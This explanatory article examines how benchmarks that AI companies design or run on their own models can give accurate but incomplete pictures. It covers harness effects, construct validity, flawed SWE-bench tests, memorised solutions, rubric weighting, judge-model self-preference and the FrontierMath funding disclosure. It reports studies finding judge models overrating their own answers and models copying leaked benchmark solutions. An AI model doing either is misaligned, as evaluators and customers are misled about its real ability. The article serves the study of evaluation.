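# AI benchmarks designed and run by the companies they score: how accurate results can give an incomplete picture

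## What a benchmark score measures and what readers take it to mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes benchmark scores with the announcement. The company has often run the tests itself, and in some cases its staff also wrote them.

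Benchmark scores have influenced the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which contributed to a loss of funding. It also describes how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the field's revival. Many people besides researchers now read the scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists engineers looking for a model's faults, managers choosing which model to deploy, regulators judging whether a system is ready for use, and journalists. Ordinary customers want to know which questions a product answers reliably, when it can stand in for a human expert and how often it makes things up. Experts quoted in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging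 AI by These Tests* (2024) thought that customers could learn little about this from the popular benchmarks.

OpenAI researchers released a benchmark called GSM8K in 2021. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down into an ability (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short answers to grade-school word problems) and a metric (the answer must match the stored one exactly). OpenAI also scored its own models on GSM8K, which makes it a *first-party benchmark*, meaning one that a company at least partly created and on which it scores its own model. A *first-party score* is any score that a company measured on its own model, whoever wrote the test. If Google ran a Google model on GSM8K, the result would be a first-party score on another company's benchmark.

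### The five inputs to a score

A language model takes in text and returns text. To do a longer job, such as fixing a bug in a large program, it needs additional software, which engineers call a *harness*. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. One selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history the model receives at each step, another carries out the model's actions and updates the record of the work, and the third, a stopping rule, ends the run.

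The harness belongs to the *test conditions*, which are everything besides the model and the tasks that affects a score. They also include the reasoning effort (how much computation the model may spend thinking before it answers), the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the subset of tasks that the tester runs. For most purposes it is enough to think of a score as the output of five inputs: the model, the tasks, the harness, the budget of effort, time and attempts, and the grading rule. Written out,

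score = average over all tasks of grade(answer of the model, in this harness, on this budget).

The model is only one of the five inputs, yet people quote the result as a fact about the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to this habit in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes an experiment, Claw-SWE-Bench, that held the prompt, budget, workspace and grading fixed. Changing the model moved scores by 29.4 points, and changing the harness moved them by 27.4. A survey of such systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), concludes that nobody can interpret a score without the configuration that produced it.

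There is no settled standard for these inputs. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on draft guidance by the end of March 2026 and said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

### True scores and representative scores

A score is true if running the same test again in the same way would give the same number, apart from chance. It is representative if the test's tasks and conditions match the *target domain* closely enough to estimate performance there. The target domain is all the tasks and circumstances that a claim about ability covers. A score can have either property without the other.

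A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that handles customer-support cases. Most cases are routine, such as a lost password. Some need several steps, and a few involve a dispute over money or blame.

| Type of case | Share of the job | Cases the agent solves | Contribution to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 95% | 57 points |
| Multi-step | 30% | 60% | 18 points |
| Disputed | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
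| Whole job | 100% | | 77% |

Suppose the company builds its benchmark only from routine cases and accurately reports that the agent solves 95% of them. A customer who takes this to mean 95% of all support cases and gives the agent the whole job will see it solve 77%, failing on 23 cases in a hundred instead of the expected five.

Testing more routine cases does not bring the score closer to the 77% success rate on the full workload. With 100 routine cases, the usual 95% margin of error puts the success rate between about 91% and 99%. With 10,000, the range shrinks to between 94.6% and 95.4%, because more data of the same kind reduces chance error but doesn't change the mix of cases. Running the same 100 cases many times has even less effect, since it averages out only the variation in the model's own answers. A random sample of just 100 cases from the full workload would serve the customer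 better. It would give a figure around 77%, uncertain by about eight points either way.

The mix of cases can also change which product looks best. A rival agent might solve 93% of routine cases, 75% of multi-step ones and 50% of disputes. It would score two points lower on the routine benchmark but solve more cases across the whole job, 83% against 77%.

A customer who sends the agent only routine cases, and has people handle the rest, can still rely on the 95% score as reported. Whether a score is representative depends on the claim it is used to support.

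### Construct validity

Unlike the support job, "reasoning", "coding ability" and "safety" have no known list of cases to sample from. Psychologists had already faced this problem. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out what construct validity requires.

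They distinguished construct validity from *content validity*, which a tester establishes by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically from it. The support benchmark lacks content validity because it samples only one part of that universe. Construct validity matters when nobody accepts any list of items or outside measure as a full definition of the quality being tested. The tester then has to state what the proposed interpretation predicts and check it. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, its scores should rise with other people's ratings of how tense a person is and should have little to do with social class. When a prediction fails, either the test or the theory behind it is at fault, and the tester has to find out which.

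Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree and showed how to estimate bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring gives a tentative lower bound of 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation. Hardly anyone reports such a range for an AI benchmark.

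Cronbach and Meehl made two other points that apply almost unchanged to AI benchmarks. First, following an earlier argument by the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, they wrote that if coaching raises pupils' marks on a test without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of what the school cares about. Tuning a model towards a particular benchmark could likewise raise its score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Second, "One does not validate a test," they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." Bean and colleagues, for example, find GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but they find the same scores less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning".

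In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues brought this criticism to machine learning. They argued that researchers had let ImageNet and the language benchmark GLUE stand for "visual understanding" and "language understanding" in general, although any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular purposes. They objected to the broad claims researchers based on these benchmarks, but did not dispute that such collections are useful.

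Cronbach and Meehl placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a test, who should state the proposed interpretation, the evidence for it, and how well that evidence supports it. Bean and colleagues checked how far the makers of language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 (2020 to 2024 for three of them). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the reviewers answered a questionnaire about what ability the authors meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how the scoring worked and what the authors claimed.

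Most articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% relied on *convenience sampling*, which means taking items that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show how well a model handles harder arithmetic.

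The review's figures for convenience sampling and real-world tasks are rough. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed 68% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time on how items were sampled and 32% on how realistic the tasks were. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which make up a good part of those in launch announcements, although industry researchers contributed to about half of the benchmarks it includes. It therefore cannot show that first-party benchmarks are worse than others, but peer review has not prevented these weaknesses, and there is little reason to expect fewer of them where nobody outside the company has reviewed the work.

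Bean and colleagues recorded what benchmark authors wrote, while Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the benchmarks themselves by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks ought to rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared ability in the benchmarks' names did, with statistical weights of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for ability.

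The BBQ benchmark, for example, is meant to detect social bias. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. When models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, the order was closer to their ranking on the reasoning benchmarks than on the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a company can publish a correct figure as a measure of bias when it mostly reflects how well its model reasons.

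If models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others, as the same data suggest, then even a narrow test may put models in roughly the right order. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), thinks it reasonable to believe that a model with a large lead on benchmarks is better, but that gaps of under a point mean very little. However, the customer with the support agent needs to know how many cases will go wrong, and can't learn that from even a correct ranking.

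### Fabrication, error and selective truth

A published score can mislead in three different ways. The first is fabrication, where the number did not come from running the test. The second is error, where somebody ran the test but did not notice that something went wrong. Desai and colleagues caught such an error in their own work when they compared their model rankings with those of an earlier study, HELM. The rankings barely agreed on four benchmarks (a correlation of 0.25, against 0.74 on the other ten that the studies shared). They traced the mismatch to the format of the models' answers and left those four benchmarks out.

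A company tells a selective truth when it reports a correct number from a test, a set of conditions or a comparison that favours its model, and readers take that number to show more than it does. Chan, a researcher who works on evaluating AI models, thinks outright fraud is rare. In his experience, the specific claims that companies make about benchmark results are almost always correct, and the problem is the headlines. He gives the example of OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with the scores of rivals tested without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. All the numbers in the comparison were accurate, but OpenAI's caption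 gave the method for its own model and did not mention that the others were tested without it.

Rerunning a benchmark is a good way to detect fabrication and error, but it is close to useless for detecting selective reporting of accurate results, because the rerun repeats the same selection.

A benchmark can give an incomplete picture without anyone intending to deceive. Routine support cases are plentiful, quick to collect and easy to grade, so an honest team in a hurry will start with them. Branford and Kraft argue that much of the harm from benchmarks comes from normal practices that each person involved could defend. But a company has a commercial interest in a high score, and when two designs are equally defensible, it can choose the one that favors its product without acting in bad faith.

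A company that designs a benchmark and scores its own model on it makes many choices that can cause accurate results to give an incomplete picture. It decides which tasks to include, how to grade them, who pays for the work, who may see the questions, and under what conditions each model runs. Once the results are in, it also decides which to publish and which rivals or human experts to compare with its own model.

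## How a developer chooses the tasks and the grading

A company's decisions about tasks and grading can move a score, sometimes by more than the gap between two rival models.

### Where the tasks come from

Benchmark builders often reuse existing work. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, consists of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer had already fixed each problem and supplied tests for the fix. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Grading software runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

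Tasks like these are real and come with a ready-made answer key. But the code is public, so a model may have been trained on both the problem and its solution. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it tends to raise scores.

A company can avoid some contamination by drawing tasks from its own private work, as Cursor, which sells an AI coding agent, did with CursorBench. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that the tasks come from sessions in which Cursor's engineers used the product. A tool called Cursor Blame traces the code they saved to a project back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs an engineer's request with the code the engineer kept.

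Jain makes a good case for the method. Public coding benchmarks concentrate on fixing bugs, while Cursor's tasks include investigating logs from live systems and running long experiments. The requests are as short and vague as real ones. One task, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, is an error trace with the single word "fix". Cursor renews the tasks every few months. It also compared benchmark rankings with measurements from live use of its product, and CursorBench's rankings matched those measurements more closely than the public benchmarks' rankings did. Cronbach and Meehl asked for this kind of evidence, which tests a prediction that could have failed.

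But the evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. The people in the sample build a coding tool, and many of the tasks come from their own company's code. A bank's programmers may ask for different things. The method also seems to leave out unsuccessful requests, because they left no saved code to trace back. That would remove some of the hardest work and raise every model's score. Cursor also chose the live measurements, and Jain describes them only in general terms.

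Cursor also has a stake in the results, because it sells a model of its own. Anthropic, whose models are among those Cursor scores, calls the company "an unusually neutral judge" because its product supports all the major models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that Cursor headlined its CursorBench scores when it launched its model, Composer 2.5, and that nobody outside the company can check them. The scores are public, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks behind them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, republishes the scores with a separate entry for each level of reasoning effort.

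*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as a quality-control tool that Cursor now uses in its marketing. A sample of Cursor's own engineers may be just what the company needs for quality control, but a customer who reads the score in an advertisement needs to know how similar their own work is to that of those engineers.

### Filtering by human reviewers

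OpenAI noticed that some SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, a hidden test required the program to print a particular warning word for word, but the software's developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model could not see. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and such tasks would make the models look safer than they were.

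OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench. It had 93 experienced Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They rated the severity of two possible faults from 0 to 3, a description too vague to work from and tests that would fail a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or more for either fault. It also dropped tasks with other serious problems. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. From the remainder, it kept as many long tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500. It released the result as SWE-bench Verified, together with the creators of SWE-bench.

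OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one. Most of the rise looks like a correction for impossible tasks in the old set, though some of it came from an easier mix. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the new set (45 of 500). This shift can't explain much of the rise. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks, its 16% would mean 20.6% on the shorter ones, and raising their share from 77.8% to 91% would lift the total only to 18.7%. A shift towards the very shortest tasks could add something more. OpenAI also checked each level of difficulty separately and found that scores had risen within the levels, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

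The review was better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Reviewers rated tasks for two faults, both of which make scores too low. Tests that accept wrong solutions make scores too high, but reviewers could report those only in a free-text box for other problems. Removing vague tasks makes the benchmark fairer to the model but also less realistic in a way the score doesn't show, because vague requests are, as Jain argues, part of a programmer's job.

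### Filtering against a model

A builder who wants a hard test can keep only the questions that certain models get wrong. This puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. If models A and B are equally good and the builder removes every question that A solves, A has failed all the questions that remain, while B may still solve some of them.

| Who solves the question | Before filtering | After filtering |
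|---|---|---|
| Both models | 30 | 0 |
| Only A | 20 | 0 |
| Only B | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| **A's score** | **50%** | **0%** |
| **B's score** | **50%** | **40%** |

The filtered test is harder for both models, but only B still solves any of the tasks. If A took the test again, it would score a little above zero, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Using a panel of models weakens the effect without removing it. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a four-model panel, including model A, that keeps a question if fewer than half of its members solve it. If exactly one of the other three models solves a question, the question is kept if A fails it and dropped if A solves it. A's result makes no difference on any other question. Including A in the panel can therefore remove some questions that A solves, but none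 that it fails.

Li proves a general version of this. If the builder replaces a panel member with an outside model and filters again, the replaced model's score on the surviving questions will be at least as high as before, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, the penalty persisted when the same models answered a differently formatted prompt. When half the panel came from one model family, other models in that family were also at a small disadvantage, although they had not voted. Li also summarises earlier experiments by Phang and colleagues, in which the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering.

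A company can therefore lower its own model's score by filtering out questions that model answers correctly, or lower a rival's score by doing the same with the rival's model. It can also make progress look faster than it is. If it filters against last year's model and then tests this year's, the old model scores near zero and the new one shows a large gain. A different model from last year that was only as good as the old one would also have shown some of that gain.

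Readers often can't tell what a filter removed from a benchmark. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for systems that recommend products, search text or predict links in databases. Seven had excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The effects may be modest. When Li restored the excluded items in one benchmark and compared models in pairs, the better-scoring model changed in only one of 15 pairs, and on only one of the two measures.

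### Tests that fail correct answers

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test, and reported its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The auditors picked 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the description didn't mention. One task, for example, was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs, but the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other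 function name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too broad. One description, from the mathematics library SymPy, covered a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three. The other seven flawed tasks had miscellaneous faults.

These flaws lower scores. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a perfect programmer working from the descriptions could solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best model was already within three points of that.

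The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them, and a task with an unfair test is much more likely to end up in such a group. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch runs 484 of the tasks because the others don't work reliably on its machines.

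Even 16.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The tests in those tasks can be passed, since o3 passed them regularly, but they could be too lenient. An audit of failures is unlikely to reveal that. Like the reviewers in 2024, the auditors mostly looked for flaws that make scores too low.

### Answers that the models had already seen

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning traced the parameter to a later release of Django, the software the task involved, and included a guess that hidden tests would check for it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months.

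To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers, and it had 15 turns to get task details from each model. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the serious cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not itself leaked the answer. All three models had memorised at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a task's description and solution when given little more than its identification number.

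Contamination raises scores and unfair tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Each problem makes the other worse, because a model that has never seen the `edit_only` fix will probably fail the task however well it programs, while one that remembers the fix can pass. Near the top of the scale, differences in score increasingly reflect what the models remember.

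OpenAI did not say what share of the tasks each model had memorised or how many points memorisation added to its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be on other tests. It gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, no credit for test items that had leaked to them. Across 20 benchmark entries, two of the models lost about 1.5 points or less, while ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place to last. This method can overstate the effect, since a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, but the other models lost far less under the same rule.

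When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen the tasks. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting the score and asked other companies to do the same.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, which the data company Scale AI had built with longer tasks. OpenAI's probe had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation about five months later, on July 8, 2026 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

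OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. After the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited them. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers' review identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the figure at about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, this is a share of the whole public set. It may still be too low, because nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

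As before, this audit found that some tests were too strict and some descriptions left out requirements. But it also found that other tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one.

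Datacurve, another company, had also audited SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. The benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

If those rates held for every model, they would narrow the range of scores. A model that really solved 80% of the tasks would score 62.5%, and one that solved 10% would score about 15%. Even a model that really solved every task would score no higher than 76%, but the best reported score is 80.3%. Thirty tasks may be too few to give a reliable rate for the whole benchmark, or the best models may be meeting hidden requirements that they remember or guess.

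Datacurve has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, which consists of 113 tasks written from scratch, according to Epoch AI. The same audit put DeepSWE's error rates at 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve's criticism of SWE-bench Pro is consistent with what others found, so its conflict of interest matters little for that criticism. But the low error rates for DeepSWE depend on Datacurve's own reporting and its choice of judge.

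The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put a note about memorisation next to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that the companies kept reporting the scores and that OpenAI did not publish its task-by-task verdicts for either audit. Without those verdicts, nobody else can rescore old results on the sound tasks alone. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as they do for its benchmark GDPval.

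### Rubrics

Software tests can check code, but they can't decide whether medical advice is good. For questions like that, many benchmark builders write a *rubric*, a list of things an answer should or should not do. A *judge model*, an AI model that grades other models' answers, then checks each answer against the rubric.

OpenAI's HealthBench works this way. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 different criteria written by people. The judge model marks each criterion as met or not met. The criteria have different weights, which the judge isn't given, and an answer loses points for meeting those with negative weights. In a made-up example, an answer about chest pain might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose points for naming a drug dose without asking about allergies.

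The weights in a rubric can alone decide which answer looks better. If a rubric gives seven points for accuracy and three for a clear, kind tone, an accurate but brusque answer gets 70%. With the weights reversed, the same answer gets 30%. A company that knows its model's habits could choose criteria that favor them. It might also do so unintentionally if its staff wrote the rubric with the same idea of a good answer that guided the model's training.

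### Judges that grade their own answers

A company may grade its model with a judge from the same family, or even with the model itself. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how this affects HealthBench scores. They had 12 models grade one another and used the majority verdict of five judges, one from each model family, as the reference. For each model, they calculated how far each judge's grades differed from the reference, after subtracting the judge's general leniency or strictness.

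GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points too many out of 100. Google's small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 too many and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.5, while Meta's Llama models did not strongly favor themselves. Overrating was worse for negative criteria and for subjects such as communication and emergency referrals. The reference is based only on the judgments of other models, so these figures measure disagreement with a consensus of models, not with doctors. Pombal and colleagues think this reference makes the bias look smaller than it is, because every model family contributed to the consensus.

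They also ran tests in which a program could determine the correct judgment. On IFEval, where models follow instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges were significantly more likely to overlook their own failures than those of unrelated models. Most of the judges were on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures. But GPT-5 judged 97% of all the criteria there correctly, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake.

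Some of a judge model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers arises because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies, mostly with older models. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and replaced that answer with another model's equally bad one. The judges often chose the replacement too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the earlier methods, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

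That is a serious objection to the older studies, but it doesn't invalidate the HealthBench result. Pombal and colleagues had already compared how each judge graded its own answers with how it graded those of unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, they also grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5 remained between 7 and 15 times as likely to overlook its own failures in the three harder groups, and the easiest group had no GPT-5 answers to compare.

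Other studies differ on the size of the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges' rankings could explain, and the effect was significant for all eight. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges rated selections made by themselves and other models. Seven gave their own selections higher marks, but no significant self-preference remained after controlling for quality. However, the judges varied a good deal, and an average near zero can hide some that favour themselves and others that do the opposite.

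Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found even less bias in *OPOR-Bench*. On a five-point scale for reports about public crises, DeepSeek-V3 gave its own reports an extra 0.03 points and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02. Yu and colleagues call these differences negligible, and they are small relative to the scale. But the two models' overall scores were only 0.02 apart, close enough that a bias this small can put the wrong model first.

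Self-preference seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a reader probably can't learn much about one company's score from an average over many judges. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, taking a majority vote among judges from several companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A company can also grade its model with a rival's model and check whether the score stays about as high.

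### Questions written by a model

Companies also use models to write the questions, which is another way a model can gain an advantage. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. Averaged over four languages, each model came first on the test it had written and graded.

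The researchers then replaced the judges with a separate program for scoring translations. The bias shrank but stayed in the same direction, so part of it came from the texts themselves. Each model tended to write in its own repetitive style, which was then easier for it to translate. The experiments used languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara, where the models' writing was least varied. All three models translated widely spoken languages almost perfectly, and the bias was hard to measure there.

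Chen and Liu (2026) looked for the same advantage in *SemVerBench*, a benchmark whose answers don't depend on taste. Each question is whether a particular version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement, such as "newer than 1.2". Of the 240 questions, 60 come from official test suites, and Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote 60 each from the same instructions. Chen and Liu discarded the models' answers and kept a question only if two independent programs agreed on the correct answer. Any advantage would therefore have to come from the choice of questions.

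| Model | Questions from its own company's model | Questions from the other companies' models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

Five of the six models did better on questions from their own company's model, but none of those differences is statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini, did significantly worse on its own questions. A possible explanation for all six results is that Gemini wrote the hardest questions. That would lower Gemini's score on its own questions and the other models' scores on questions from elsewhere, without any favouritism.

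The experiment was also too small to be conclusive. With 60 questions from a model's own company and 120 from the others, a difference must be about 12 points to be clearly more than chance. An advantage of four or five points, enough to reorder most of the models in the table, would probably have gone unnoticed.

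## Who pays for the test and who can see the questions

A benchmark with private tasks needs someone to pay experts to write them and someone to keep them secret. A company whose models will be scored can gain an advantage by doing either, even if it never trains on the questions.

### Advantages that need no training on the questions

A company that can read the questions can tune its model to their style. Suppose a mathematics test accepts only answers that a program can check, such as whole numbers. The company writes thousands of new problems of that kind and rewards its model for each correct final answer. The model's score rises because it gets better at working out small cases and guessing the pattern, but it may be no better at proving theorems.

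A company that has the questions and answers can run the test as often as it likes while it develops a model, and keep the changes that raise the score. If an outside organisation runs the test once per release, the company learns only how the finished model did.

A sponsor can also require the test's developers to get its consent before disclosing its funding, which lets it decide when the public learns who paid.

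### The FrontierMath agreement

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Each answer is a number or another exact expression, so a program can check it.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

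Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, thanked OpenAI for its support. This was the first public hint of the company's involvement. For the previous six weeks, the public had taken FrontierMath for an independent test that no AI company could see. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out in January 2025 that the paper's four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Even the new version didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers.

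Many of the mathematicians didn't know either. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors. In reply to the post, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and that it had access to the data. Epoch later added in a statement that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch didn't name the company to contributors, but not why it didn't tell many of them that an AI company was involved.

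Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Other forum users urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, since outsiders can't easily check what a company trains on, and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing. Several people pointed out that a promise not to train on the problems doesn't stop a company from using the test to guide development.

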